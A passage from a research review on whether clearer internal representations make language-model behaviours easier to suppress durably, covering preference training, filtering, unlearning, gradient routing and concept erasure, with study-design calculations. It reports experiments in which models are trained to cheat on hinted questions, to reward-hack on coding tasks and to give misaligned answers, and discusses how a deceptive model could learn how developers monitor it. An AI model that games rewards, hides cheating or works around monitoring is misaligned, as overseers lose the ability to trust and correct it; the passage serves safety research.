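N(r), the number of training examples needed to restore the behaviour, depends on which examples are used. Training on the behaviour itself tests whether someone could restore it on purpose, while training on unrelated text tests whether ordinary development would restore it by accident. N(r) should be compared with the number needed to bring a model that never learned the behaviour up to the same level. If the restricted model needs far fewer, it probably kept most of what it had learned.

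### Preference training that leaves the mechanism in place

A study of toxicity in GPT-2 by Lee, Bai and colleagues gave an early reason to distrust results measured right after training. DPO more than halved the model's toxicity, but the parts of the model that promote toxic words were almost unchanged. Training had shifted the activations slightly, so those parts switched on less often. The model kept its ability to produce toxic text, and a simple change after training brought the toxicity back.

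Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, asked whether this is typical of preference training. They describe a behaviour by a small set of directions in activation space, which they call a chart. With φ for the activations of selected neurons and U for the chart's directions, they approximate the probability of the behaviour as

p(behaviour) ≈ σ(β · (Uᵀφ + τ))

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training can change the behaviour by moving the directions U, which they call rewriting. It can also leave U alone and change how far the activations extend along those directions (Uᵀφ), how strongly the output responds (β) or where the threshold lies (τ). They call all of these reweighting, and the GPT-2 result is an example.

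To compare a chart before and after training, they compute the overlap

S = (1/r) ‖U₀ᵀU₁‖²

where r is the number of directions and the bars stand for the root of the summed squares of all the entries. S is 1 if the two charts span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to repeat itself more or less often, and to be more or less sycophantic. After DPO the overlap with the original chart averaged 0.939, and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) it averaged 0.745. Running DPO after SFT did not move the chart back.

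Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward-based training mostly reweights it. However, DPO may have preserved the chart simply because it changed the behaviour so little. On one of their two behavioural measures, the models trained towards and away from sycophancy ended at 0.89 and 0.44 with SFT, but at 0.37 and 0.34 with DPO. The other measure shows the same contrast. A fairer comparison would stop training once each method had changed the behaviour by the same amount.

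"Rewriting" is also a strong word for what SFT did, since the original chart was still 81 to 97 per cent as good as the new one at separating cases with the behaviour from cases without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a preserved chart doesn't show which other change altered the behaviour.

If preference training leaves a behaviour's mechanism in place and SFT changes it, a behaviour restricted by preference training should return more easily than one restricted by SFT. Testing this requires retraining the restricted models.

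### How much of the behaviour returns

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour in several ways and then tried to bring it back. Their main model, GPT-OSS-20B, has 20 billion parameters, more than most models in this literature.

They gave it one of two kinds of misbehaviour. With a narrow trigger, the model cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that an MIT researcher chose option E. With a broad trigger, it misbehaves in ordinary conversation, as models often do after fine-tuning on insecure code. The model with the broad trigger gave misaligned answers to 29.5 per cent of open-ended prompts.

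The training data a developer can use depends on what triggers the behaviour. To train against cheating, He and colleagues used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. The broad misbehaviour has no cue to target, so they used 500 general safety conversations.

They compared SFT on these examples with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also proposed a new method, PEARL. It builds on earlier findings that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model that has begun to misbehave tends to carry on. PEARL works as follows:

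1. Collect answers in which the model misbehaves.
2. Cut each answer off at a random point.
3. Let the model continue from there, and also answer the same prompt from the beginning.
4. Reward the continuations that return to good behaviour.

Another method, Prefix-SFT, uses the same cut-off answers but trains the model to imitate a fixed correction after each one. The table gives the results for cheating. The cheating rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without a hint but answers in the planted wrong way with a hint. It was 26.1 per cent in the original model and 70.3 per cent after training to cheat.

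| Method | Accuracy without hints | Cheating just after suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.2% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 56.8% | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

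After 2,000 examples, cheating had risen above its level in the original model for three of the four methods. Ordinary reasoning data unrelated to hints roughly doubled the cheating rate for every method tested. A developer who measured cheating only at the start would have missed both effects.

None of the four methods clearly reduced capability here, since the original model scored 57.5 per cent without hints and a test of 200 questions is too small to detect differences of a point or two. Losses were easier to see in the smaller Qwen3 4B, whose accuracy had fallen from 53.8 to 46.8 per cent during the training to cheat. SFT left it at 47.4, PEARL raised it to 49.7, and GRPO after a round of SFT lowered it to 40.8. GRPO alone made the model worse on every measure, with an accuracy of 25.1 per cent and a cheating rate of 74.8. SFT held up better than PEARL in this model after 2,000 cheating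 examples, so PEARL was not always the most durable method.

For the broad misbehaviour, He and colleagues retrained the suppressed models on insecure code. They also trained the original model, which had never misbehaved in this way, on the same code. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

| Starting model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
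| Original, never misaligned | 1.5 | 13.3 | 19.1 | 26.5 |
| Suppressed with SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| Suppressed with Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Suppressed with GRPO after SFT | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Suppressed with PEARL after SFT | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

All the suppressed models in the table had learned to misbehave and then learned not to, and they resisted the insecure code better than the original model, which had done neither. This seems to favour the view that exposure helps for this behaviour, but the suppressed models had also trained on 500 safety conversations that the original had not. Training the original model on the same conversations before the insecure code would show whether the earlier misbehaviour contributed anything.

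Here too, results just after suppression poorly predicted the later ranking. Of four methods tested on 48 prompts not used in training, Prefix-SFT had the lowest rate just after suppression (1.2 per cent) and the highest after 18,000 examples (12.5 per cent). PEARL's rate rose from 1.6 to 2.0 per cent. Both methods had used the same misbehaving answers, so seeing bad beginnings was not enough, and it apparently also matters that the model practises its own ways of recovering from them. However, part of PEARL's advantage over GRPO came from sampling more answers. When He and colleagues gave both methods the same number and left out the round of SFT, the rates after 18,000 examples were 0.1 per cent for PEARL and 1.5 per cent for GRPO.

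PEARL's rewards came from the same judge model that scored the final answers, so PEARL might have learned to raise that judge's scores without improving its answers. Three other judge models gave the same ranking after 18,000 examples, which makes this unlikely.

Training on unrelated reasoning data did not bring back the broad misbehaviour. Where SFT had been used to suppress it, this training lowered the rate further, from 3.6 to 0.9 per cent. The same extra training can therefore undo one restriction and leave another intact, so a durability result for cheating can't replace one for toxicity.

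These results don't support the prediction from geometry. Cheating returned about equally after SFT and GRPO, and the broad misbehaviour returned more after SFT. The test is indirect, because GRPO differs from DPO and the models and behaviours also differ. He and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether PEARL lasts because it moves the representation further or for some other reason.

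### Leaving the knowledge out of training

All of these methods start from a model that can already misbehave. The strongest argument against the view that clear representation makes behaviour easier to control is that a model can't return to something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested this argument with knowledge about biological threats, using harmless but related facts as a stand-in.

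They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with extra instructive and scientific text in the last 50 billion. Their strong filter removed every document flagged by the list of key terms, which was 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. In the final stage, a weaker version kept flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless, so it removed only 5.0 per cent. The filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

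Ignorance was difficult to measure because always picking the longest of the four answers on the standard test of this knowledge scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.6 per cent and the weakly filtered one 33.9. Chance is 25 per cent, so the filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. On the version of the test that hides the options, it removed the whole margin. Scores for general academic knowledge hardly changed, at 45.7 per cent without the filter and 44.7 with it.

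They then trained the models for two passes over 24,453 scientific documents on the filtered subject, 305 million tokens in all. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards in the comparison. Further training on encyclopaedia articles, which had quickly undone circuit breaking, did not raise the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues say that their test was small in absolute terms. It used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, and someone who can run a little fine-tuning can usually run more. They expect a lack of suitable text to be the real obstacle, since the benchmark and its documents cost more than 200,000 dollars to produce. It is still unknown how much text, and of what quality, would restore the knowledge. They also worked only with base models and question-answering tests,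 and a better attack might recover more.

A more basic limit of filtering is that the filtered models could still answer questions about a biology paper when the prompt included its abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. But no combination of safeguards withstood further training together with information supplied in the prompt. Filtering limits what a model can recall, so it helps little if the model can look the facts up, although a person with the same search tool could also find them without the model.

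They also trained models on documents full of false biology, hoping to do more than keep them ignorant. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised the test scores it was meant to lower. They suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biology and so better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

Removing knowledge after training can also change a model's propensities. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, trained Mistral 7B to shift its activations on hazardous text along a direction for truthfulness. Its score on hazardous knowledge fell from 55.7 per cent to chance, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice truthfulness test rose from 28.2 to 34.1 per cent. Training the model to remove that direction from the same activations lowered its accuracy on the truthfulness test to 24.1 per cent. Anyone who removes biology knowledge this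 way therefore also has to check the model's truthfulness.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or drop a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the model either read them without learning to predict them or, in what they call removal, saw a placeholder instead.

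They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured

slowdown = training compute of the filtered model / compute that an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

In the largest models, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, and document filtering produced a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both figures grew with model size. The measure somewhat favours token filtering, because the method acts directly on which tokens a model learns to predict. But the other tests gave similar results. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and after token filtering the correctness of free-text medical answers fell at least tenfold. Performance fell slightly in biology and hardly at all in other subjects.

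Rathi and Radford tested durability by training the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text until they predicted it as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many training tokens to reach that point as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Document filtering therefore had a much smaller advantage than in *Deep Ignorance*. Medicine is a broader subject than dual-use biology, so a document filter may miss more of it, but the two studies also used different models and compared filtering with different safeguards.

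Relative to the size of the original training run, larger models needed less further training to recover, whichever method Rathi and Radford had used. A growing slowdown therefore doesn't mean growing durability. The amount of further training needed fell more slowly for filtering than for unlearning. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through the filter.

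Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models could still recognise medical tokens. A linear probe distinguished medical from other tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-filtered model refused held-out medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

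A model can clearly represent where a subject begins and ends while having learned very little about it. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to tell tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Consistent with this, probes on the models trained on filtered data did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease, where both kinds of text were unfamiliar. A developer could get such a model to refuse medicine as a whole, but would have trouble getting it to discuss one branch and refuse another.

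### Whether knowledge and propensity need opposite treatment

O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that training a model on bad data helps a developer restrict its propensities, while filtering out such data works for restricting precise knowledge. This would reconcile their results with those on toxic training data.

Toxicity fits the conjecture, at least immediately after the restriction is applied, since DPO worked better on models that had trained on some toxic forum posts. There is less evidence on durability. O'Brien and colleagues ran a small test on two existing 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, one of which had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was much more likely to give harmful answers when the prompt contained a series of examples, but it was slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model to further training on harmful answers.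 The evidence for the conjecture's claim about propensities therefore comes mainly from the prompt results.

The biology results fit the conjecture as far as recall is concerned. The medical experiment complicates it for developers who also want to control how a model responds when the subject comes up. Medicine is a kind of knowledge, but filtering out documents made refusal training work worse, much as clean data made toxicity harder to restrict. Removing tokens made refusal training work better, so the filtering method mattered at least as much as the kind of behaviour.

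Another, simpler explanation for the contrast between biology and toxicity is that a filter may work only if it removes nearly all the relevant text. Dual-use biology has a specialised vocabulary and appears in few documents, so a list of key terms catches most of it. Hostility appears everywhere and uses ordinary words, and a model trained only on clean web text still continued provocative prompts in a toxic way. On this account, filtering works better on precise knowledge only because such knowledge is easier to remove completely. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, which fits this explanation. Deciding between the two explanations would require filtering a propensity that is rare in the training text and easy to identify.

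Deception is a harder case because it involves both a tendency and knowledge. A model that deceives its developers needs some tendency to do so. It also needs a general grasp of what other people believe, which it can pick up from almost any novel, and it may need specific knowledge of how developers test and monitor models. If the conjecture is right, developers should keep examples of deception in the training data and filter out the specific knowledge. To do this, Rathi and Radford suggest filtering out text about evaluations and monitoring. They expect their results to carry over to misalignment but did not test this.

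In the closest experiment, Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, but the benefit mostly disappeared after post-training. Their filter removed both stories about misbehaving AI and technical text about oversight, so the result can't be attributed to removing either one alone. A model could also choose the deceptive action in their test without knowing how to carry it out. He and colleagues trained a model to cheat using examples in which it noticed a hint, decided to follow it, and then carried on as if it were solving the problem. They scored only the final answers, not this small act of deception, and the hint gave the model all the knowledge it needed.

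Filtering would probably work less well for deception than for medicine. A lie uses the same words as an honest statement, so a model can't recognise deception by unfamiliar tokens. An agent might also use the files and instructions it reads while working to learn how its developers monitor it, just as the filtered biology models used the abstracts in their prompts. Filtering could still help against a model that plans around tests it remembers from training, but it would do little against one that works out from its surroundings that it is being tested.

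## Designing a study that could settle the question

To settle the question, researchers would have to change how clearly a model represents a behaviour, keep everything else the same, and then try to restrict the behaviour by several methods. Existing experiments each do part of this, but on different models and behaviours, so their results can't simply be combined.

### What the study would have to show

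1. Fix the measure of representation before testing control. Of the four measures that Bhattarai and Alhanai tried, some predicted steerability far better than others. Someone who tries 20 independent combinations of measure and layer has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result even if no relation exists.
2. Show that the model uses the representation. If it doesn't, there is no reason to expect a clearer version to help. Adding a direction shows only that it is sufficient to change the behaviour, as Joshi and colleagues point out, so the researcher should also remove the direction and check that the behaviour weakens.
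3. Change the representation without changing how often the behaviour appears in the training data or how often the untreated model shows it. Either of these could make the behaviour easier or harder to restrict. Researchers can hold the frequency fixed by design, but they can only check the base rate after training.
4. Include at least one control method that does not read the representation, such as prompting or DPO. Otherwise the measures of clarity and control may share a term.
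5. Report cost and durability. A damaged model can look well controlled, and a restriction that looks complete can wear off under further training. Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that better separation might improve steering while making the text less fluent, which they did not test.
6. Use several behaviours and model sizes. Exposure seems to help with toxicity but not with hazardous biology, so a result for one behaviour may reverse for another.
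7. Predict control for behaviours that played no part in finding the relation. Even new questions about a familiar behaviour can give a different answer. In the experiment of Tice and colleagues, documents about misaligned AI made the base model worse on the scenarios they covered but left its misalignment rate on other scenarios at 40 per cent.

The table gives a rough judgement of how the main kinds of study do.

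| Requirement | Correlation across behaviours | Detection against control | Pretraining mixtures | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure fixed first | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Representation in use | Partly | Tested directly | Partly | No |
| Representation changed alone | No | No | No | No |
| Control method that does not read it | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost and durability | Rarely | Cost only | Cost, sometimes durability | Yes |
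| Several behaviours and sizes | Yes | Several models, usually one behaviour | Rarely | Several sizes, one subject |
| Prediction for unseen behaviours | No | No | No | No |

Studies that compare detection with control get a "partly" in the first row because they usually choose the detecting direction in advance but search over layers and strengths afterwards. No study gets a "yes" or "partly" for predicting unseen behaviours or for changing the representation alone. Predicting unseen behaviours mostly requires collecting more of them. Changing the representation alone is harder and needs tools that most of these studies did not use.

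### Building the concept into the network

One option is to give the model a dedicated place for each concept. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model with a "concept module" between its last layer and its output. The module splits the activation h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

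Each Kᵢ is the direction of a labelled concept, and kᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the model detects that concept. The Uⱼ are directions for concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. An automatic annotator labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, and one term of the training loss penalises the model for failing to detect them. Each Kᵢ is a parameter of the model, so researchers don't have to estimate it from examples.

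Madsen and colleagues also trained series of models with and without the module, using the same data, optimiser and schedule, to compare prediction loss and interpretability. Researchers could run DPO against toxicity on such pairs and see which model becomes less toxic. However, the module adds parameters and labels as well as structure, and the two series had slightly different compute budgets. A closer comparison would keep the module in both models and shuffle the toxicity labels in one. Both would then train on the same text with the same number of labels, but only one would learn to associate the toxicity label with toxic text.

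This can fail in two ways. First, training the model to predict text well may cause a concept's activation to carry other information, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, the toxicity activation might come to encode that a text is from a forum. Madsen and colleagues limit leakage by replacing the model's own detections with the true labels during part of training. Second, the model may bypass the module. Since ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to h, even if ε carries all the information the model needs. Randomly dropping ε during training discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

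*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser, 2025) describes a lighter method that needs far fewer labels. It pulls labelled examples of a concept towards a direction chosen in advance, using labels for fewer than 0.1 per cent of examples. In the demonstration, the method steers a model away from the colour red or deletes red from it. Whether it would work for something as diffuse as hostility is an open question.

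### Routing what the model learns

Another option is to control which part of the network learns from which text. Training adjusts each weight by its gradient, a measure of how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these adjustments depending on the example. For an activation a and a mask m between 0 and 1, they replace

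a → m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The two terms add up to a, so the model computes exactly what it would have computed anyway and has the same loss on that example. Only the learning changes.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in this way. They let the gradient through only one of the residual stream's dimensions in layers 6 to 18 wherever the next word was "California". They could then make the model write about California by adding a single number to that dimension. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed, also became associated with the dimension, an effect they call absorption.

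For toxicity, a researcher could route toxic tokens to a few dimensions in one model and route an equal number of randomly chosen tokens the same way in another. Both models would train on the same text with the same loss function, and routing would disrupt their training roughly equally. Absorption would help by drawing in toxic text that the labels missed, but it could also draw in anger. The routed direction would then be easy to find but no more specific to toxicity than before.

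The study closest to such an experiment concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by subverting the task. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of new parameters to Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned it on records of coding tasks, half of which contained reward hacking. A fifth of the hacking records were labelled as hacking, and these updated only one of the two sets, which the researchers deleted after training. The model then hacked in none of 99 new tasks, even when prompted to do so. A control model trained on the same records with the same extra parameters, but without this routing, hacked in about 80 per cent.

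The two models trained on the same records, so the frequency of hacking in the data can't explain the gap between them. The gap is good evidence that where a model learns a behaviour affects how easily a developer can remove it. But deleting the routed parameters works only because the behaviour is located in them, so this control method depends on what the researchers changed. Applying the same DPO to both models before any deletion would be a fairer test. Each method also had only one training run. The benefit appeared only when the models were prompted to hack, since without that prompt the control model also hacked in fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks.

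Supervised training suits this study better than reinforcement learning, because the study has to hold fixed how often the behaviour appears, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training examples. Ward and colleagues also used routing in reinforcement learning with an eight-billion-parameter model, and some kinds of hacking never emerged during training because the model was already earning the reward from another kind. Routing had therefore changed how often the behaviour appeared.

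A variant by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, gives some idea of the extra computation required. They confined knowledge of biology to a small set of parameters in a 254-million-parameter model, then set those parameters to zero. Relearning biology took 350 steps of further training, as many as after strict data filtering and seven times as many as after a standard unlearning method. The model needed about 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. The variant also switches off the biology parameters whenever the model trains on text labelled as ordinary, so it changes the computation as well as the learning and would need its own control with randomly chosen text.

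Routing has to start before the model learns the behaviour. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) examined moving hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a trained model, and found that masking gradients kept new knowledge out of the original parameters but left existing knowledge in place. Most pretrained models already represent toxicity, so researchers would have to train a model from scratch or choose a behaviour that the pretrained model does not yet represent.

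### Relabelling the same examples

The simplest way to vary the representation is to change the labels on the training data. Two models train on the same toxic and civil posts, equally often and in the same order, but one gets the true labels and the other gets those labels shuffled. If the true labels sharpen the representation of toxicity, the researcher can remove the labels and compare how easily prompts or DPO restrict toxic output in each model.

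If the label comes before a post, the model can learn to write abuse after "toxic" and civil text after "civil". That is likely to change its base rate of toxicity when there is no label. A label placed after the post only trains the model to recognise what it has read, because the model processes text from left to right and so the post can't depend on the label. Recognition should then improve with less effect on what the model writes, although the base rate still needs checking.

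The main risk is that true labels will not improve the model's representation of abuse enough. Li and colleagues found that adding a great deal of toxic text made probes only slightly better, and labels may add nothing for a model that already recognises most abuse. The model might also compute whether text is abusive only at the label's position, leaving its other activations unchanged. Researchers could detect both problems by running a probe on unlabelled text before they spend money on testing control.

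Inoculation prompting is a related case, since it adds an instruction to otherwise unchanged examples. Ward and colleagues included it in their 32-billion-parameter experiment, where it held the hacking rate below about 5 per cent when no prompt asked for hacking. The control without routing also held the rate below that level, so the meaning of the instruction may have contributed little. Comparing the inoculation instruction with an unrelated one of the same length would help test this.

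### Erasing a linear concept

The three methods above aim to make a representation clearer. Erasure makes it less readable, and it can be applied to a model that already exists. *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest change to the activations that leaves no covariance between them and a label. With x for an activation and z for its label (1 for toxic, 0 for civil), the version that knows the label is

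x′ = x − Σxz Σzz⁻¹ (z − average z)

where Σxz is the covariance between activation and label and Σzz is the variance of the label. For two groups, Σxz Σzz⁻¹ is just the difference of means μ. If toxic and civil texts are equally common, every toxic activation moves by −μ/2 and every civil one by +μ/2, so the two averages coincide. The ordinary version applies one fixed transformation to every activation and doesn't need the label while the model runs.

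Erasure can fail because the information survives in another form. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a nonlinear classifier may still recover a concept after linear erasure. A network's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover it too. The paper also distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each part of it. For example, the remaining toxicity signal might point in one direction in medical texts and in the opposite direction in sports texts. The two signals cancel over the whole dataset, but a model that also encodes the topic can still recover toxicity. Nonlinear methods erase more, but *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the guarantees of existing ones as limited and proposes a method whose guarantees hold under stated conditions.

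Turning a feature down doesn't erase it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a soft filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. A newly fitted probe was as accurate afterwards as before (89.3 per cent, averaged over three models and seven targets), because larger weights could make up for the shrinkage. The researcher therefore has to fit a new probe after every edit. Generating text is also necessary, because lower probe accuracy alone doesn't show whether behaviour has changed.

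Erasure also damages some models more than others. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) removed gender from representations used to predict people's professions. The edit preserved more of the useful information in Llama and DeepSeek than in the older BERT, apparently because the larger models kept gender and profession further apart. The same edit might therefore harm a model trained on clean text more than one trained on toxic text, and the difference would look like an effect of the representation. Erasing an unrelated concept of similar strength from both models would help estimate how much harm the procedure itself does.

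An erasure study should not rely on steering alone to measure control. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering by removing a concept's direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations are standardised. In that case, a researcher who erased toxicity with LEACE and then measured control with this kind of steering would be applying the same operation twice.

### How many behaviours the study needs

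For a correlation across behaviours, the sample size is the number of behaviours. Using more questions per behaviour makes each measurement more precise, and measuring more layers adds points to the plot, but neither increases the sample size.

The number needed follows from Fisher's transformation. If r is a correlation over n behaviours, atanh(r) has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). To detect a true correlation r in 80 per cent of studies, with the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, atanh(r) has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Therefore

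n ≈ 3 + (2.80 / atanh(r))²

| True correlation | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.76 | 11 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai report a correlation of 0.76 between their signal-to-noise ratio and steerability across all dataset-layer pairs. Planning a study around that figure would be optimistic, because the two measures share a term. For a study that uses prompting or DPO as the control method, 0.3 seems a safer guess. By the same sample-size formula, a study with 38 datasets, like theirs, can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.44 or more, and one with 50 behaviours, like Bas and Novak's, can detect about 0.39 or more.

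These are minimum numbers, for two reasons. First, measurement error weakens correlations. If the measures of clarity and control each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.35, and the study will need 62 behaviours instead of 29. Second, related behaviours provide less information than unrelated ones, so 26 personality traits are a poor substitute for 26 different kinds of behaviour. If the 85 behaviours form 17 families of five, and members of a family correlate at 0.5 in both clarity and control, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2. The 85 behaviours then provide about as much information as 43 unrelated ones.

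A study this large would also make a null result informative. If the observed correlation were zero, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from −0.21 to 0.21 with 85 unrelated behaviours, but from −0.60 to 0.60 with 11, which would rule out very little. The test on unseen behaviours needs a second set of behaviours, large enough to detect a correlation of the size found in the first.

The causal claim may need fewer behaviours. Researchers could pick 34 behaviours and use the concept module or labels to sharpen the representations of a random half in one model and the other half in a second model. Each behaviour would then have a sharpened and an unsharpened version, and differences in general ability between the two models would largely cancel out. Thirty-four behaviours give 80 per cent power if the average gain in control is half the standard deviation of the gains. The design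 assumes that sharpening the representation of one behaviour does not affect the others, so closely related behaviours, such as flattery and sycophancy, should go in the same half.

### How much of an effect passes through the representation

Testing the claim about mediation requires a different calculation. In the following invented example, toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and every model gets the same DPO training.

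| Training data | Representation of toxicity | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | As the clean data leave it | 40 |
| With toxic posts | As the toxic posts leave it | 20 |
| With toxic posts | Held at the clean model's level | 35 |

The toxic posts lower the final toxicity by 40 − 20 = 20 points. When the researcher stops the posts from sharpening the representation, they lower toxicity by only 40 − 35 = 5 points. The sharper representation therefore accounts for the other 15 points, or 75 per cent of the effect.

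To hold the representation at the clean model's level, the researcher has to erase just enough of it, since full erasure would take it below that level. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) could be used to adjust the amount, because the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. The partial erasure also has to stay in place during DPO, or the training may restore what it removed.

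The figure of 75 per cent depends on several assumptions.

- The groups of models differ only in their data. If the model with toxic posts also trained on more text, part of the 20 points may come from that.
- Blurring the representation does nothing else. Suppose that it also damages the model in a way that adds 10 points of toxicity. The third figure would have been 25 without the damage, so the direct effect would be 15 points and only 5 would pass through the representation.
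- The measure captures everything relevant about the representation. If toxic posts also improve it in ways that a linear probe can't detect, the blurring may miss them, and the calculation counts them as a direct effect.
- If the researcher only measures the representation and adjusts for it statistically, nothing else may influence both the representation and control. General ability is an obvious candidate, and adjusting for it is no simple remedy, because the toxic posts may have changed it too.
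- The representation is worth the same with either kind of data.

A fourth group, with clean data and a sharpened representation, would test the last assumption. If its toxicity is 25, sharpening lowers toxicity by 15 points with either kind of data. If it is 38, sharpening lowers toxicity by 15 points with toxic posts but only 2 without them, so its share of the total reduction is 75 or 10 per cent, depending on the comparison used. Joshi and colleagues point out that researchers must specify which variables stay fixed in a counterfactual, and in this case that choice would determine the answer. It is better to publish all four toxicity scores than a single percentage.

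Results also vary between training runs. If final toxicity has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs and each group has two runs, the 95 per cent interval around the 75 per cent figure extends from about 50 to 100. Eight runs per group narrow it to about 62 to 88. With four groups, that makes 32 runs, which would take 640,000 GPU hours at the 20,000 that Tice and colleagues needed for each of their models. Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so 32 runs with one billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, like those of Li and colleagues, should take a little over 4,000 GPU hours. It seems sensible to run the full design at that size and repeat the most important comparison in a few larger models.

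### What each outcome would mean

The table assumes that the study met the other requirements. In particular, a new probe must confirm that the representation changed as intended. If it didn't, the experiment tested none of the claims that depend on changing it.

| Outcome | Predictive claim | Causal claim | Mediated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity predicts control for unseen behaviours, but nobody has changed the representation | Supports | Open | Open |
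| Clarity predicts control, but sharpening the representation changes nothing | Supports | Refutes | Refutes |
| Clarity doesn't predict control across 85 behaviours, but sharpening it improves control | Refutes, except for a weak relation | Supports | Open |
| Sharpening improves steering but not prompting or DPO | Open | Supports for steering only | Open |
| Sharpening improves control, but the gain disappears after further training | Open | Supports for short-lived control only | Open |
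| Toxic data improve control equally when the representation stays fixed | Open | Open | Refutes |
| Toxic data improve control much less when the representation stays fixed | Open | Supports | Supports for the share that disappears |
| Toxic data sharpen the representation, but control doesn't improve | Open | Open, since a stronger propensity may cancel a gain | Refutes for the overall effect |
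| No relation across behaviours and no effect of sharpening, both with narrow intervals | Refutes | Refutes | Refutes |
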